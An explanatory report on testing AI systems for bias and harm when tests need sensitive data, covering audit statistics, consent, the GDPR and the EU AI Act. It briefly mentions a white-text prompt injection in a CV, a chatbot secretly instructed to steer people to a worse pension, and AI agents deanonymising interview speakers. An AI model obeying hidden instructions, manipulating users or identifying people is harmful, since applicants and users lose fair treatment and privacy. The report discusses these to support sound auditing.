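# Testing AI systems for harm when the test needs sensitive data about real people

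## What is being tested and whose data are needed

Companies, researchers and regulators test AI systems to find out whether the systems harm people. Some of these tests need sensitive data about real people, such as a record of who is disabled, a private conversation or a photograph of a face. In a hypothetical example, a company sells a CV-screening tool, which reads job applications and decides which ones a recruiter will see. An employer puts 10,000 applications through the tool, and it rejects 7,000. The company wants to know whether the tool rejects disabled applicants more often than others.

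The total of 7,000 rejections does not show whether the tool rejects disabled applicants at a higher rate. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants are disabled. If the tool rejects 700 of them and 6,300 of the other 9,000, the rejection rate is 70% for both groups. If it rejects 800 disabled applicants and 6,200 others, the rates are 80% and about 69%. Because the total is the same in both cases, a maker who does not know which applicants are disabled cannot tell the two cases apart.

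Withholding information about disability from the tool does not help either. A two-year gap in someone's employment may reflect an illness, so a tool that marks down gaps will also mark down people who have been ill. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a study of AI hiring software, makes this objection to "fairness through unawareness", the practice of withholding a characteristic from a system in the hope that the system will ignore it. Disability can still be inferred from proxies, which are other facts associated with it. The tool can therefore disadvantage disabled applicants while its maker holds no data that would reveal the problem.

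### Kinds of test

An AI evaluation is an organised test of what an AI system does, or of what happens when people use it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measurement, which assigns a number or category to something, from evaluation, which interprets the result in its context. The 80% rejection rate is a measurement, and somebody still has to judge whether the gap comes from the tool or from something else, such as the kinds of job that the two groups applied for. The paper also argues that benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers) capture a system's immediate output but miss most of what follows once people rely on it. This affects how much personal information a test needs, because a benchmark can often use made-up questions, while a test of how people respond to a system has to involve real participants.

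In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether AI agents, models that can take steps such as web searches by themselves, could name the speaker in an interview transcript that contained no names. They ran 15 configurations of commercial and freely downloadable models on 822 transcripts and checked each answer against the speaker's known identity.

A bias audit tests whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, audited the hiring decisions of 29 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They generated candidate profiles for 177 occupations from public labour-market data, explicitly stated each candidate's race, gender and disability, and calculated how much weight each model gave to those facts and to qualifications. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*,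 gave eight AI platforms matched fictitious résumés to look for racial and gender bias. Webster also checked whether the platforms could assess candidates at all, because a tool that cannot tell a strong application from a weak one may look fair just by treating everyone alike. Neither audit needed data about real applicants, but the maker of the CV-screening tool does need some because its question is about 10,000 people who actually applied.

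Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes it as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. In a typical session, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), testers are told what the model is not supposed to do, then try one prompt after another until the model does it. A red-teamer working on the CV-screening tool might hide a line of white text in an application, telling the software to rank that candidate first. People sometimes use "red teaming" for AI testing in general. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* warns against this because red teaming is one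 phase of a broader process, and a system that passes it is not necessarily safe.

A deception evaluation tests whether an AI system misleads people, or how well it can. A researcher might ask volunteers to discuss two pension plans with a chatbot that has hidden instructions to steer them towards the worse one, and count how many choose it.

A child-safety test checks whether a system puts children at risk, for example whether an image generator refuses requests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Under many laws, CSAM includes images made by AI, so if the generator fails to refuse, the test itself may have produced an illegal image.

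### How real people enter a test

People come into these tests as labels, as inputs, as outputs or as participants, and the risks to them differ.

A label is a fact about a person that the tester uses to sort the results, such as an applicant's ethnicity or disability. Bias audit methods usually start from a table that already contains these labels. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops statistical tests for whether a gap between groups exceeds a limit set beforehand. It leaves missing labels to future research and mentions privacy protections as one reason labels go missing. The label may be something the applicant chose not to tell the employer. If the audit file leaks or a hiring manager opens it, people who had no need to know about an illness learn of it, and one of them may hold it against the applicant. A wrong label also does harm, because it puts a false statement about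 someone on file and distorts the comparison between groups. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore asks auditors to settle the purpose, access rights and retention period before they collect anything.

Inputs are the material that the system works on during the test, such as a photograph for a face-recognition system or a stored conversation for a chatbot. This material can reveal a great deal about a person, even if the tester has no interest in who they are. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a divorce also describes a spouse, who never used the chatbot or agreed to anything. Staff or contractors may read the exchange. Removing names gives limited protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent with full internet access identified users of the discussion site Hacker News and participants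 in interviews for the AI company Anthropic from pseudonymous profiles and conversations alone.

A test can also produce data about a person when the tester never set out to collect any. If a tester checks whether an image generator will undress a woman in an ordinary photograph, and it does, the tester has made a nude image of her. A tester who asks a chatbot for a private phone number may get a real one. In Wen and Li's evaluation, the correct answer is always a real person's name. They built their transcripts from public web pages about people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, a discussion site. When they told the models to protect privacy, some responses withheld the name, but in 37% of those the agent had already retrieved it during its search. A tester who keeps full logs would therefore hold the name even where the final answer omits it. People whose data appear in these ways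 will probably never hear of the test, so they cannot object to it or ask the tester to delete the data.

Participants are the people on whom a test is carried out. Both the experience of the test and the data it produces can harm them. The volunteer whom the chatbot steered to the worse pension may still believe what it said after the test, or may feel foolish on learning the truth. The researcher also holds a record of how easily that person gives way to pressure, which a fraudster could exploit. Consent is difficult because a test of deception is no longer fair if the volunteer knows exactly what the deception will be. If somebody reuses the transcript in another test, the participant's data also become an input to that test.

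### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymised data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (the "data subject"). Even information that is neither secret nor embarrassing, such as a job title, is personal data if the holder can identify the person it relates to.

Special category data are the personal data that EU and UK law protects most strictly, forbidding their use unless particular conditions apply. They cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, although bias audits often need them. Biometric data come from technical processing, so the photo in an applicant's file is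 personal data but not biometric data, unlike the numerical template that software computes from it to recognise the face.

Pseudonymised data have names replaced, but someone with further information can still trace the data to people. The maker of the CV-screening tool might replace each name with a code and lock the list that matches codes to names in a separate system. Anonymised data cannot reasonably be traced to anyone. In Europe the current guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of EU data protection authorities. Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which can happen without a name. The chance of identification has to be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

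The draft illustrates the point with a street camera. Many people in the picture wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. If the maker deletes only the name from a job application, the remaining details can single out the applicant in the same way. The table uses invented figures to show how many of the 10,000 applicants still fit one such record as a reader takes each detail into account.

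| Detail left in the record | Applicants who fit all details so far |
|---|---|
| Woman | 5,000 |
| Born in 1988 | 150 |
| Lives in Truro | 3 |
| Used to work as a marine biologist | 1 |

None of these details is unusual, but only one applicant matches all of them, so anyone who finds an online professional profile with the same four facts can learn her name. The rest of the record then reveals that she is disabled and that the tool rejected her. Without the job history, she would be one of three possible matches, but the auditor needs that history to check whether the tool treated similar candidates alike. Wen and Li cite an estimate from 2000 that postcode, gender and full date of birth are enough to single out about 87% of the US population. A record like hers also affects the rest of the file, because the EDPB would treat the whole dataset as personal data if even some of the people in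 it remain identifiable. The exception is when the holder handles the identifiable and non-identifiable parts separately.

Identifying details are harder to remove from CVs than from tables because much of the information is in ordinary sentences. Wen and Li took transcripts whose speakers the models could identify and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the sample. This was an unfavourable case for anonymity, since every speaker had public web pages and the transcripts drew on them. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, because nobody outside the company has a list of the interviewees' identities. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends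 that holders of anonymised data repeat their checks from time to time.

Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises a case about comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, which an EU agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The court held that such data are not always personal data for every holder, because the recipient may have no realistic way to find out who wrote the comments. If the maker of the CV-screening tool sends coded records to an independent researcher, the records may be anonymous for the researcher but personal data for the maker. Under the EDPB draft, they also remain personal data for a contractor who works on the maker's behalf. The definition of personal data looks stable for now. White's *EU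 member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) reports that the member states want to keep it, with added wording on pseudonymisation, as they negotiate changes to the GDPR.

### Whose interests conflict

The people whose data are used in an audit want control over who learns what about them, while the people whom an untested system harms have an interest in testing. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 report that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's", and a review from the same year that found bias testing widely absent from the market for hiring algorithms. The two groups sometimes overlap. For example, a disabled applicant risks exposure if the system's maker records her disability and unfair rejection if it does not. Often they are different people,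 because an audit uses the data of past applicants and mainly benefits later ones.

Some of the people harmed are not in the data. A blind person who gave up on applying because the online form did not work with a screen reader is not among the 10,000 in the data, so comparing rejection rates will not reveal the harm to him. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* calls this "unobserved discrimination" and argues that audits should cover recruitment and access as well as the system's decisions. Such audits would need information about people who never applied.

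Testers want complete and accurate data, since missing labels can hide a real difference or create a false one. Testers also face risks, because they may have to look at abusive images or read distressing conversations, and may break the law by holding the material a test needs.

The company under test usually controls the system and most of the records, and it has mixed reasons to help. An audit can find a fault before a customer does, but it can also produce evidence for a rejected applicant's lawsuit, and a company that does not ask about disability will not hold that evidence. Outsiders have reason to check for themselves. The same survey cites 2020 research which found that vendors' claims about reducing bias frequently do not match any technically defensible definition of fairness. However, every outside check lets more people see applicants' records.

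## Deciding whether a test justifies using real people's data

The maker of the CV-screening tool could ask all 10,000 applicants whether they are disabled. Everyone who answers takes on some risk, even if the audit proves useless, so the maker should know beforehand what the answers could show. It helps to decide, in this order, what claim the test must support, what to measure, how little data would be enough, whether a less intrusive source would do, and what conditions would end the collection.

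### From the claim to the data

The maker's claim that the tool is fair is too vague to test. A testable version would be that, among this employer's applicants, the tool's acceptance rate for disabled people is no more than five percentage points below its rate for everyone else. The wording of the claim also determines whether the test needs data about real people. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide from the US Center for Democracy & Technology, distinguishes disparities that affect real people from biases in how a system represents people. Invented candidates may be enough to test for biased representation, but not to test the maker's claim about acceptance rates.

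The choice of measurement then determines what data the test needs, and how much. To compare acceptance rates, an auditor needs each applicant's group and the tool's decision. To compare errors, such as how often the tool rejects qualified people, someone must also establish who was qualified. In *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) worked through an audit of a model that predicts income. Comparing how often the model correctly recognised positive cases in each group required about 1.6 times as many people as comparing how often it gave a positive answer.

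To compare acceptance rates, the auditor needs only one column for disability and one for the decision, not names, diagnoses or the text of the CVs. If those columns show a gap, the auditor may need work histories to explain it, but the maker can wait until then before providing them. The professional network LinkedIn set similar limits for measuring racial bias. According to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), the company aimed to use as little personal data as the measurement allowed, avoid assigning any member a single race or ethnicity, and let members opt out.

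Before asking anyone for sensitive data, the maker can submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a two-year employment gap. If the tool marks down the CV with the gap, the maker has found a fault without using any applicant's record. If it does not, real disabled applicants may still fare worse for reasons that the invented CVs did not include. Bogen lists other methods, including interviewing users, using existing datasets that already record the characteristic, and searching for clusters of people with bad outcomes without identifying their group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys six families of techniques for handling incomplete demographic data. With these options, a company can hardly cite missing data as a reason not to test, and it has less justification for collecting extensive sensitive data from everyone.

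Before the first answer arrives, the maker should write down what would end the collection. Reasons to stop might include reaching the planned number of answers, a hiring manager opening the file, or the employer dropping the tool. Fixing the number in advance also limits false alarms, which become too frequent when an auditor checks the results every week and stops at the first significant gap. Sometimes the maker should not start collecting at all. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) argues that for some systems the greater harm comes from deploying them at all, and that collecting demographic data then draws attention to a smaller problem that looks fixable.

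### How many people the test needs

Suppose a tool accepts 50% of one group and 45% of another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that gap (the test's "power") and, if there is no gap, only a 5% chance of reporting one in either direction. With groups of equal size, the formula that Singh and colleagues give comes to:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

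The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket adds up the random variation in each group's results. That variation is greatest when the acceptance rate is 50%, so 50% is a cautious planning figure when the true rate is unknown. The last term is the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people.

Now suppose the smaller group makes up 2% of applicants. A random sample would need about 78,000 people to include 1,560 from that group. The auditor can manage with fewer, because such a sample contains enough other applicants to estimate their acceptance rate very precisely, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group. With these unequal shares, the formula gives a sample of about 40,000, including 790 people from the small group. That is still four times the maker's whole pool of applicants,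 and some 39,000 people would disclose a characteristic only to serve as the comparison.

Targeted sampling, in which the auditor chooses how many people to draw from each group, greatly reduces the total number of people needed. The table compares three plans that each have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 50% and 45%.

| Sampling plan | From the small group | From everyone else | Total |
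|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of applicants | 790 | 38,900 | 39,700 |
| Small group limited to 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| Equal groups | 1,560 | 1,560 | 3,120 |

Equal groups need the fewest people overall, but roughly twice as many members of the small group are asked to disclose something as in the random sample. If disclosure is much more dangerous for them than for everyone else, the middle plan may be better. Targeted sampling also requires somebody to know who belongs to the group before sampling starts. An employer may have that information because applicants asked for adjustments at interview. Otherwise the auditor might recruit through a disability organisation, whose members may differ from other disabled applicants. Singh and colleagues warn that such selective participation can bias the estimate, and a larger sample does not remove that bias.

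A group that makes up 2% of the 10,000 applicants has 200 members. The tool accepts 30% of applicants overall, so equal treatment would mean accepting about 60 of them. If the tool's true acceptance rate for the group is 25%, which would mean accepting about 50, the audit has only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. An auditor who counted 50 acceptances could not rule out a one-point advantage for the group or an eleven-point disadvantage. The gap must be about eight points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

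The 1,000 disabled applicants in the earlier example are enough to detect a gap of about four percentage points, so a test would clearly show the 11-point gap between rejection rates of 80% and 69%. Smaller groups that combine characteristics, such as disabled women over 60, may have too few people for any test. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how high a group's rejection rate must be before it counts as evidence, and finds that a very small group may never provide enough evidence, however large the gap. For example, a tool that rejects 70% of all applicants will reject every member of a group of eight by chance almost 6% of the time.

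An audit of a small group can therefore miss a serious problem. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), which studied tests for bias in educational prediction models, tells researchers to check their tests' statistical power before concluding that a model is unbiased. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company auditing its own model might start by assuming the model is unfair and require evidence that it is not. This approach is more honest but needs a lot of data. With 200 people in the group, an audit of even a perfectly fair tool would fail more than half the time to show that the tool's gap was under five points.

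The maker could pool three hiring rounds of 10,000 people each, which would give it about 600 people from the group and an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 30%. It would have to keep the data for longer and leave the tool unchanged between rounds. If pooling is impossible, the maker should either limit its claim to gaps of eight points or more, or not ask the 200 people for sensitive information, since disclosing it would expose them for a test that can't reliably detect a smaller gap.

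### What happens when nobody measures

The ethical case for collecting sensitive data starts with the harm that continues when nobody measures it. For nearly 50 years, the Privacy Act of 1974 has restricted what US federal agencies may collect about people and share with each other. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a long experiment in data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more than a purpose requires. A 2021 presidential order required agencies to look for racial and other disparities in their programmes. Of the 25 agencies whose plans the researchers read, 21 named missing demographic data as an obstacle. The researchers also studied ten large agencies in detail, and none systematically collected demographic data that it could link to its programmes' performance.

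Some of the gaps made a comparison impossible. In one disaster-grant programme, only successful applicants gave their demographic details, so nobody could compare them with the applicants who were turned away. The maker of the CV-screening tool would have the same problem if it surveyed only the 3,000 people the tool accepted.

Data minimisation also did not always keep race out of the files. When farmers applying for one subsidy did not state their race, US Department of Agriculture staff guessed it by looking at them, which reduced the farmers' privacy and produced poor data. The department had banned the practice in 2011, but its software still required an entry in 2019, and over two-thirds of the programme's race records came from staff guesses.

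Missing data mainly harms the people it leaves out. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of COVID-19 in the United States, where state and local authorities often failed to record patients' race. This hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until data collection and estimation improved. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (2025), a study of essential online services, reports that many people have difficulty when a service asks for their ethnicity, and warns that patchy records could hinder work against discrimination. People with good reason to distrust the question can therefore end up with the least protection.

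This argument justifies collecting data only when the data would lead to a finding and the finding would lead to a change. The agencies show that a lack of data blocks audits, but not how many of those audits would have led to better treatment.

### Objections to collecting, and what can answer them

A file of applicants' disabilities may leak. Veale and Binns proposed in 2017 that a trusted third party hold such data, so that the company under test never has them. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, can go further by letting several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit mathematically how much any one person's record can change a published result. The noise matters little for 9,000 people but can hide a small gap among 200. These methods reduce the danger of a leak, although Gupta and colleagues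 doubt that they are a complete solution for government. None of the methods gives applicants a say in what the authorised holder does with their data.

Whoever holds the data may later use it for something else. McCullough and Villeneuve (2025), in *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, imagine a company that collects applicants' characteristics for a fairness test and then uses them to target job advertisements. Governments also repurpose data. In 2019 the US government built a tool from prisoners' demographic and criminal records to assess their risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons received instructions to use the tool to choose whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Andrus and Villeneuve also point to the US immigration agency, which bought mobile-phone location data to model the movements of undocumented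 immigrants.

Gupta and colleagues' answer is to give the data to the office that looks for disparities and never to the office that decides individual cases. Under this arrangement, the US Treasury's tax analysts could study race, but the staff who select taxpayers for audit could not see it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the same separation to hiring software, where the audit has access to protected characteristics but the part that scores candidates does not. A person reviews suspect decisions, because an automatic correction based on a false alarm could harm the candidate it was meant to help.

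Restricting access to the data within a company keeps it from a curious hiring manager, but protects it much less against a new owner or a court order. The best protection against those is to delete the individual answers once the auditor has calculated the rates. Privacy objections also deserve some scrutiny when they come from the organisation that an audit might embarrass. When the US consumer finance regulator planned to publish data on individual mortgages, some lenders objected on privacy grounds. The regulator found that they offered little evidence, and consumer advocates replied that similar data had been public for years without any sign of harm to borrowers.

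Forms that force people into categories can do harm. A survey that offers only "male" and "female" hides non-binary applicants and any bias against them. Letting people describe themselves is more respectful and usually more accurate, but it splits the sample into smaller groups, which makes bias against them harder to detect. Self-description can also measure the wrong thing, because a recruiter who discriminates by appearance may see a person's race differently from how that person describes it. The auditor should choose which data to collect based on the claim being tested, and can use interviews for groups too small for statistical analysis.

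A company may also measure a problem and then not fix it. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people, most of them at technology companies, who worked on or close to algorithmic fairness. Some said that companies without a clear plan to fix discrimination preferred not to look for it, for fear of lawsuits. The worst outcome for an applicant is that a company collects the data, finds a gap and does nothing, because the applicant has then given up some privacy and gained no protection. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* calls for processes that push or oblige teams to resolve the problems an assessment finds. Collecting the data is justified only if the company commits to acting on the results. The CV-screening maker, for example, could commit in writing to suspend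 the tool if the gap exceeds five points, and name the person who has the power to suspend it.

Even when a company sincerely tries to fix a problem, the result depends on who defined the problem. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that companies that hold the data and choose the measure can adjust their systems until they pass, without improving anyone's experience. Publishing the claim and the measure before the test makes it harder for companies to do this.

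### When people should be able to refuse

Legal requirements aside, the ethical case for consent is strongest when a test does something to people or asks them for new information. A volunteer who discusses pensions with a manipulative chatbot and a job applicant who reveals a disability for an audit must both agree to take part. Agreement means little if refusing seems risky, and an applicant may reasonably suspect that leaving the question blank will count against them. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes "manufactured consent", where an organisation satisfies the formal rules but people have no meaningful choice. The maker can reduce the pressure by having an outside body ask the question and ensuring that the employer never learns who answered.

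Letting people choose whether to share their data can bias the results. In the earlier case, the tool rejects 800 of 1,000 disabled applicants and about 69% of everyone else. Suppose the maker asks about disability after the decisions go out, and 150 of the 200 accepted disabled applicants answer but only 250 of the 800 rejected ones do. The rejection rate among those who answer is 62.5%, so the tool will appear to favour disabled people even if every other applicant replies. Asking before the decision avoids this distortion, though people who expect discrimination may still stay silent.

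This is the main argument for an opt-out where the data already exist. LinkedIn chose an opt-out, whereas McCullough and Villeneuve want consent to be affirmative, informed and ongoing. An opt-out seems defensible if the auditor uses records that the company already holds, produces only group totals and tells people in a message they are likely to read. An opt-out does not justify asking people for new information or adding a guessed label to someone's file. Consent can also become outdated. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest telling people later how their data served the audit and asking whether they still agree.

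Individual consent gives the other members of a group no say. If 300 disabled applicants share their data, the findings also describe the 700 who refused, and a company could use those findings to identify disabled applicants in future. McCullough and Villeneuve define data justice as an individual and collective right to choose whether, how and for what ends a dataset represents people. Taken literally, this definition lets a group veto a dataset that would represent it.

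A veto works best where a group has institutions that can exercise it. Some Indigenous tribes have run their own data collection and rejected outside definitions of membership such as "blood quantum", a measure of ancestry. Disabled applicants have no common body that could exercise a veto. They disagree with one another, and a company could choose the representatives most likely to say yes. If some refused on everyone's behalf, the others would have no evidence of discrimination while the tool kept rejecting them. Andrus and Villeneuve favour data cooperatives, in which members pool their data and decide together who may use them, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee decides. A cooperative could withhold its members' data from the tool's maker without blocking an audit of everyone else.

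Giving a scattered group a say in the categories, the measure and the stopping conditions is more workable than giving it a veto. The case for a veto is stronger when exposure could endanger the whole group, as it could for undocumented migrants. If such a group refuses to be counted, the maker should take that as a reason to keep the tool from being used on its members, because nobody will be able to check how it affects them.

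Whether the tester profits matters less than who benefits. *Can AI be Consentful?* gives the example of a medical system that learns from patients at public hospitals in poorer areas and then serves wealthier patients at private ones. An audit can similarly put past applicants at risk to benefit later ones, while the maker gets a better product. A commercial audit can still be worth doing. Charities can run careless audits too, but a maker that earns money from the result has a reason to prefer a flattering measure. It can also usually afford a slower, less intrusive method, and it can pay participants, provided the payment is not so large that people who need the money cannot afford to refuse. If the maker wants the audit mainly as a certificate to show customers and has set aside nothing for repairs, it has no good reason to ask applicants about their health.

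## What data protection, discrimination and research law allow

Even an audit that is worth its risks can be illegal. Before the maker of the CV-screening tool records anyone's disability, it needs a rule that permits this, and the rule depends on the country, the characteristic and the maker's role. EU and UK law forbid the use of special category data, with listed exceptions. The United States has no such general ban, but separate federal laws cover hiring, lending, health records and children's data, and some states add their own.

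### The two locks in the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a tester who uses special category data must satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9. Article 6 applies to all personal data and requires at least one of six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or "legitimate interests". Article 9 forbids the use of special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. A tester therefore needs only an Article 6 basis to use an applicant's age or sex, but also needs an Article 9 exception to use data on her disability or ethnic origin.

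Consent is a weak legal basis when an employer asks applicants for sensitive data. The GDPR requires people to give consent freely, and an applicant may not feel free to refuse. For this reason, the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent call employers' reliance on consent from current or future employees problematic. People may also withdraw consent at any time, which could remove part of the sample halfway through an audit. Consent is a stronger basis if an outside body collects the answers. It is usually safer for the maker to rely on a different legal basis and still let applicants refuse.

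Its basis under Article 6 would then probably be legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this basis, final since November, set three conditions, which a company has to assess and document before it starts:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. "Finding out whether the tool rejects disabled applicants more often" is clear enough; "improving our products" probably is not.
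- The company must have no less intrusive way to achieve its purpose just as effectively.
- The applicants' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. This depends partly on what applicants would expect to happen to their data.

The company must also tell applicants which interest it is pursuing. The EDPB warns against choosing this basis merely because it looks less demanding than the others.

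A legal obligation may become a better basis for processing the data in December 2027, when the EU's rules for high-risk AI start requiring makers of hiring tools to look for bias. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB accepts a similar argument for online platforms, whose duty to protect minors can be a basis under Article 6 of the GDPR if the processing is necessary and proportionate.

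None of this satisfies the second requirement, which is that the use of sensitive data must fall under an exception in Article 9 of the GDPR. One exception covers data that people have plainly made public themselves, but few applicants write openly about a disability, and those who do may differ from the rest. The exceptions for research and for substantial public interest both need support in EU or national law, which the EU's AI Act now provides for bias audits.

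The GDPR amendments under negotiation could change these rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October, but testers must follow the current Articles 6 and 9 until any amendments become law.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

The AI Act (2024) distinguishes providers, which develop a system and market it under their own name, from deployers, which use it. The maker of the CV-screening tool is a provider and the employer is a deployer. The tool counts as high-risk because it filters job applications. Article 10(5) of the original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special category data to find and correct bias.

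*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an overview by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, declares that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, which ties Article 4a to the matching exception in Article 9 of the GDPR. The regulation also postponed the main duties for hiring tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but lawmakers wanted providers to be able to look for bias while they prepare.

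Article 4a allows the use of special category data only "exceptionally" and only where strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, so the size of an audit can affect whether it is legal. The maker will struggle to argue that it strictly needs health data from 200 people to look for a five-point gap that an audit of that size cannot reliably detect. It will also struggle to justify collecting diagnoses when a yes-or-no answer about disability is enough.

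The company must meet all six of the following conditions. The first is that the test cannot be done effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, list synthetic data as an option companies could consider before collecting training data, but Article 4a requires a company to establish that synthetic data would not be effective. The maker could record what it learned from its paired invented CVs and explain why they cannot answer the question about real applicants.

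Two conditions concern security. The company must put technical limits on re-use of the data and apply state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation. It must also control and document access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can open the file. Under these conditions, the company could not later use the answers to target job advertisements, and a hiring manager should not be able to see them.

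Another condition in Article 4a forbids the company to transmit the data to other parties or give them access in any other way. Read literally, this rules out some of the best protections. An employer could not give applicants' answers to the maker, and neither company could give them to a university for an independent check. The condition is also hard to reconcile with Veale and Binns's proposal for a trusted third party. The GDPR does not count a contractor that works on a company's instructions as a "third party", but Article 4a uses the words "other parties", which may be wider. Secure multi-party computation might satisfy the condition, since no participant sees another's data, though Article 4a does not mention it.

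The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If the audit finds no bias, the company must delete the data when the retention period ends. To pool data from three hiring rounds, it must set a period long enough to cover all three and be able to justify it. It can keep anonymous totals after deletion, such as 800 rejections among 1,000 disabled applicants. However, a total of eight rejections in a group of eight reveals what happened to every member, so it may not be anonymous.

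Finally, the company must record why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked. This is in addition to the GDPR's requirements, which normally include a data protection impact assessment when a company uses special category data on a large scale. The assessment is a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures that reduce them.

#### Who may rely on it

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The bias they are looking for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and they must meet the same six conditions. The paragraph does not require them to look for bias, but an employer can have good reason to test, because EU discrimination law may hold it responsible for a tool that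 puts disabled applicants at an unjustified disadvantage.

Article 4a does not cover independent auditors, journalists or academics who test somebody else's system, because they are neither its provider nor its deployer. They would need another exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as the one for research, or would have to work for a company that Article 4a covers. Article 4a also applies only to special category data. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, limits this to the categories in Article 9 of the GDPR and its counterparts in two related laws. These do not include criminal convictions, which the GDPR restricts separately.

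Lawmakers very probably meant the permission in Article 4a to cover tests done before a system reaches the market, when bias is easiest to fix. Read literally, the Act could deny providers that permission, because it does not apply to testing before that point except in real-world conditions. But Article 4a refers to duties that cover training and testing data, which providers mostly use before launch, and the recital mentions preparation for those duties.

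For an audit of a tool already in use, the maker's permission is less certain than the employer's. The maker's permission refers to duties about the data sets used to develop the system, and the Act defines "testing data" as data for evaluating a system before launch. The maker could argue that its audit checks the data for the next version. The employer doesn't need that argument because its permission isn't tied to those duties.

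The employer is also the party from which applicants most want to hide a disability. Two designs could deal with this:

- The maker sends applicants the survey itself and matches the answers to coded decisions from the employer. It passes no answers back.
- A separate office at the employer, with no role in hiring, collects the answers and runs the maker's analysis. It sends back only totals for large groups.

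The first design protects applicants better, but the second has a firmer legal basis. Official guidance may settle some of these questions. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in 2026 that the European Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which would cover bias detection.

#### The authorities' objections

Lawmakers made Article 4a stricter than the Commission had first proposed. In January 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal (EDPB and EDPS 2026). They accepted that bias detection sometimes needs sensitive data, but wanted a narrower permission. The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists four requests on this point.

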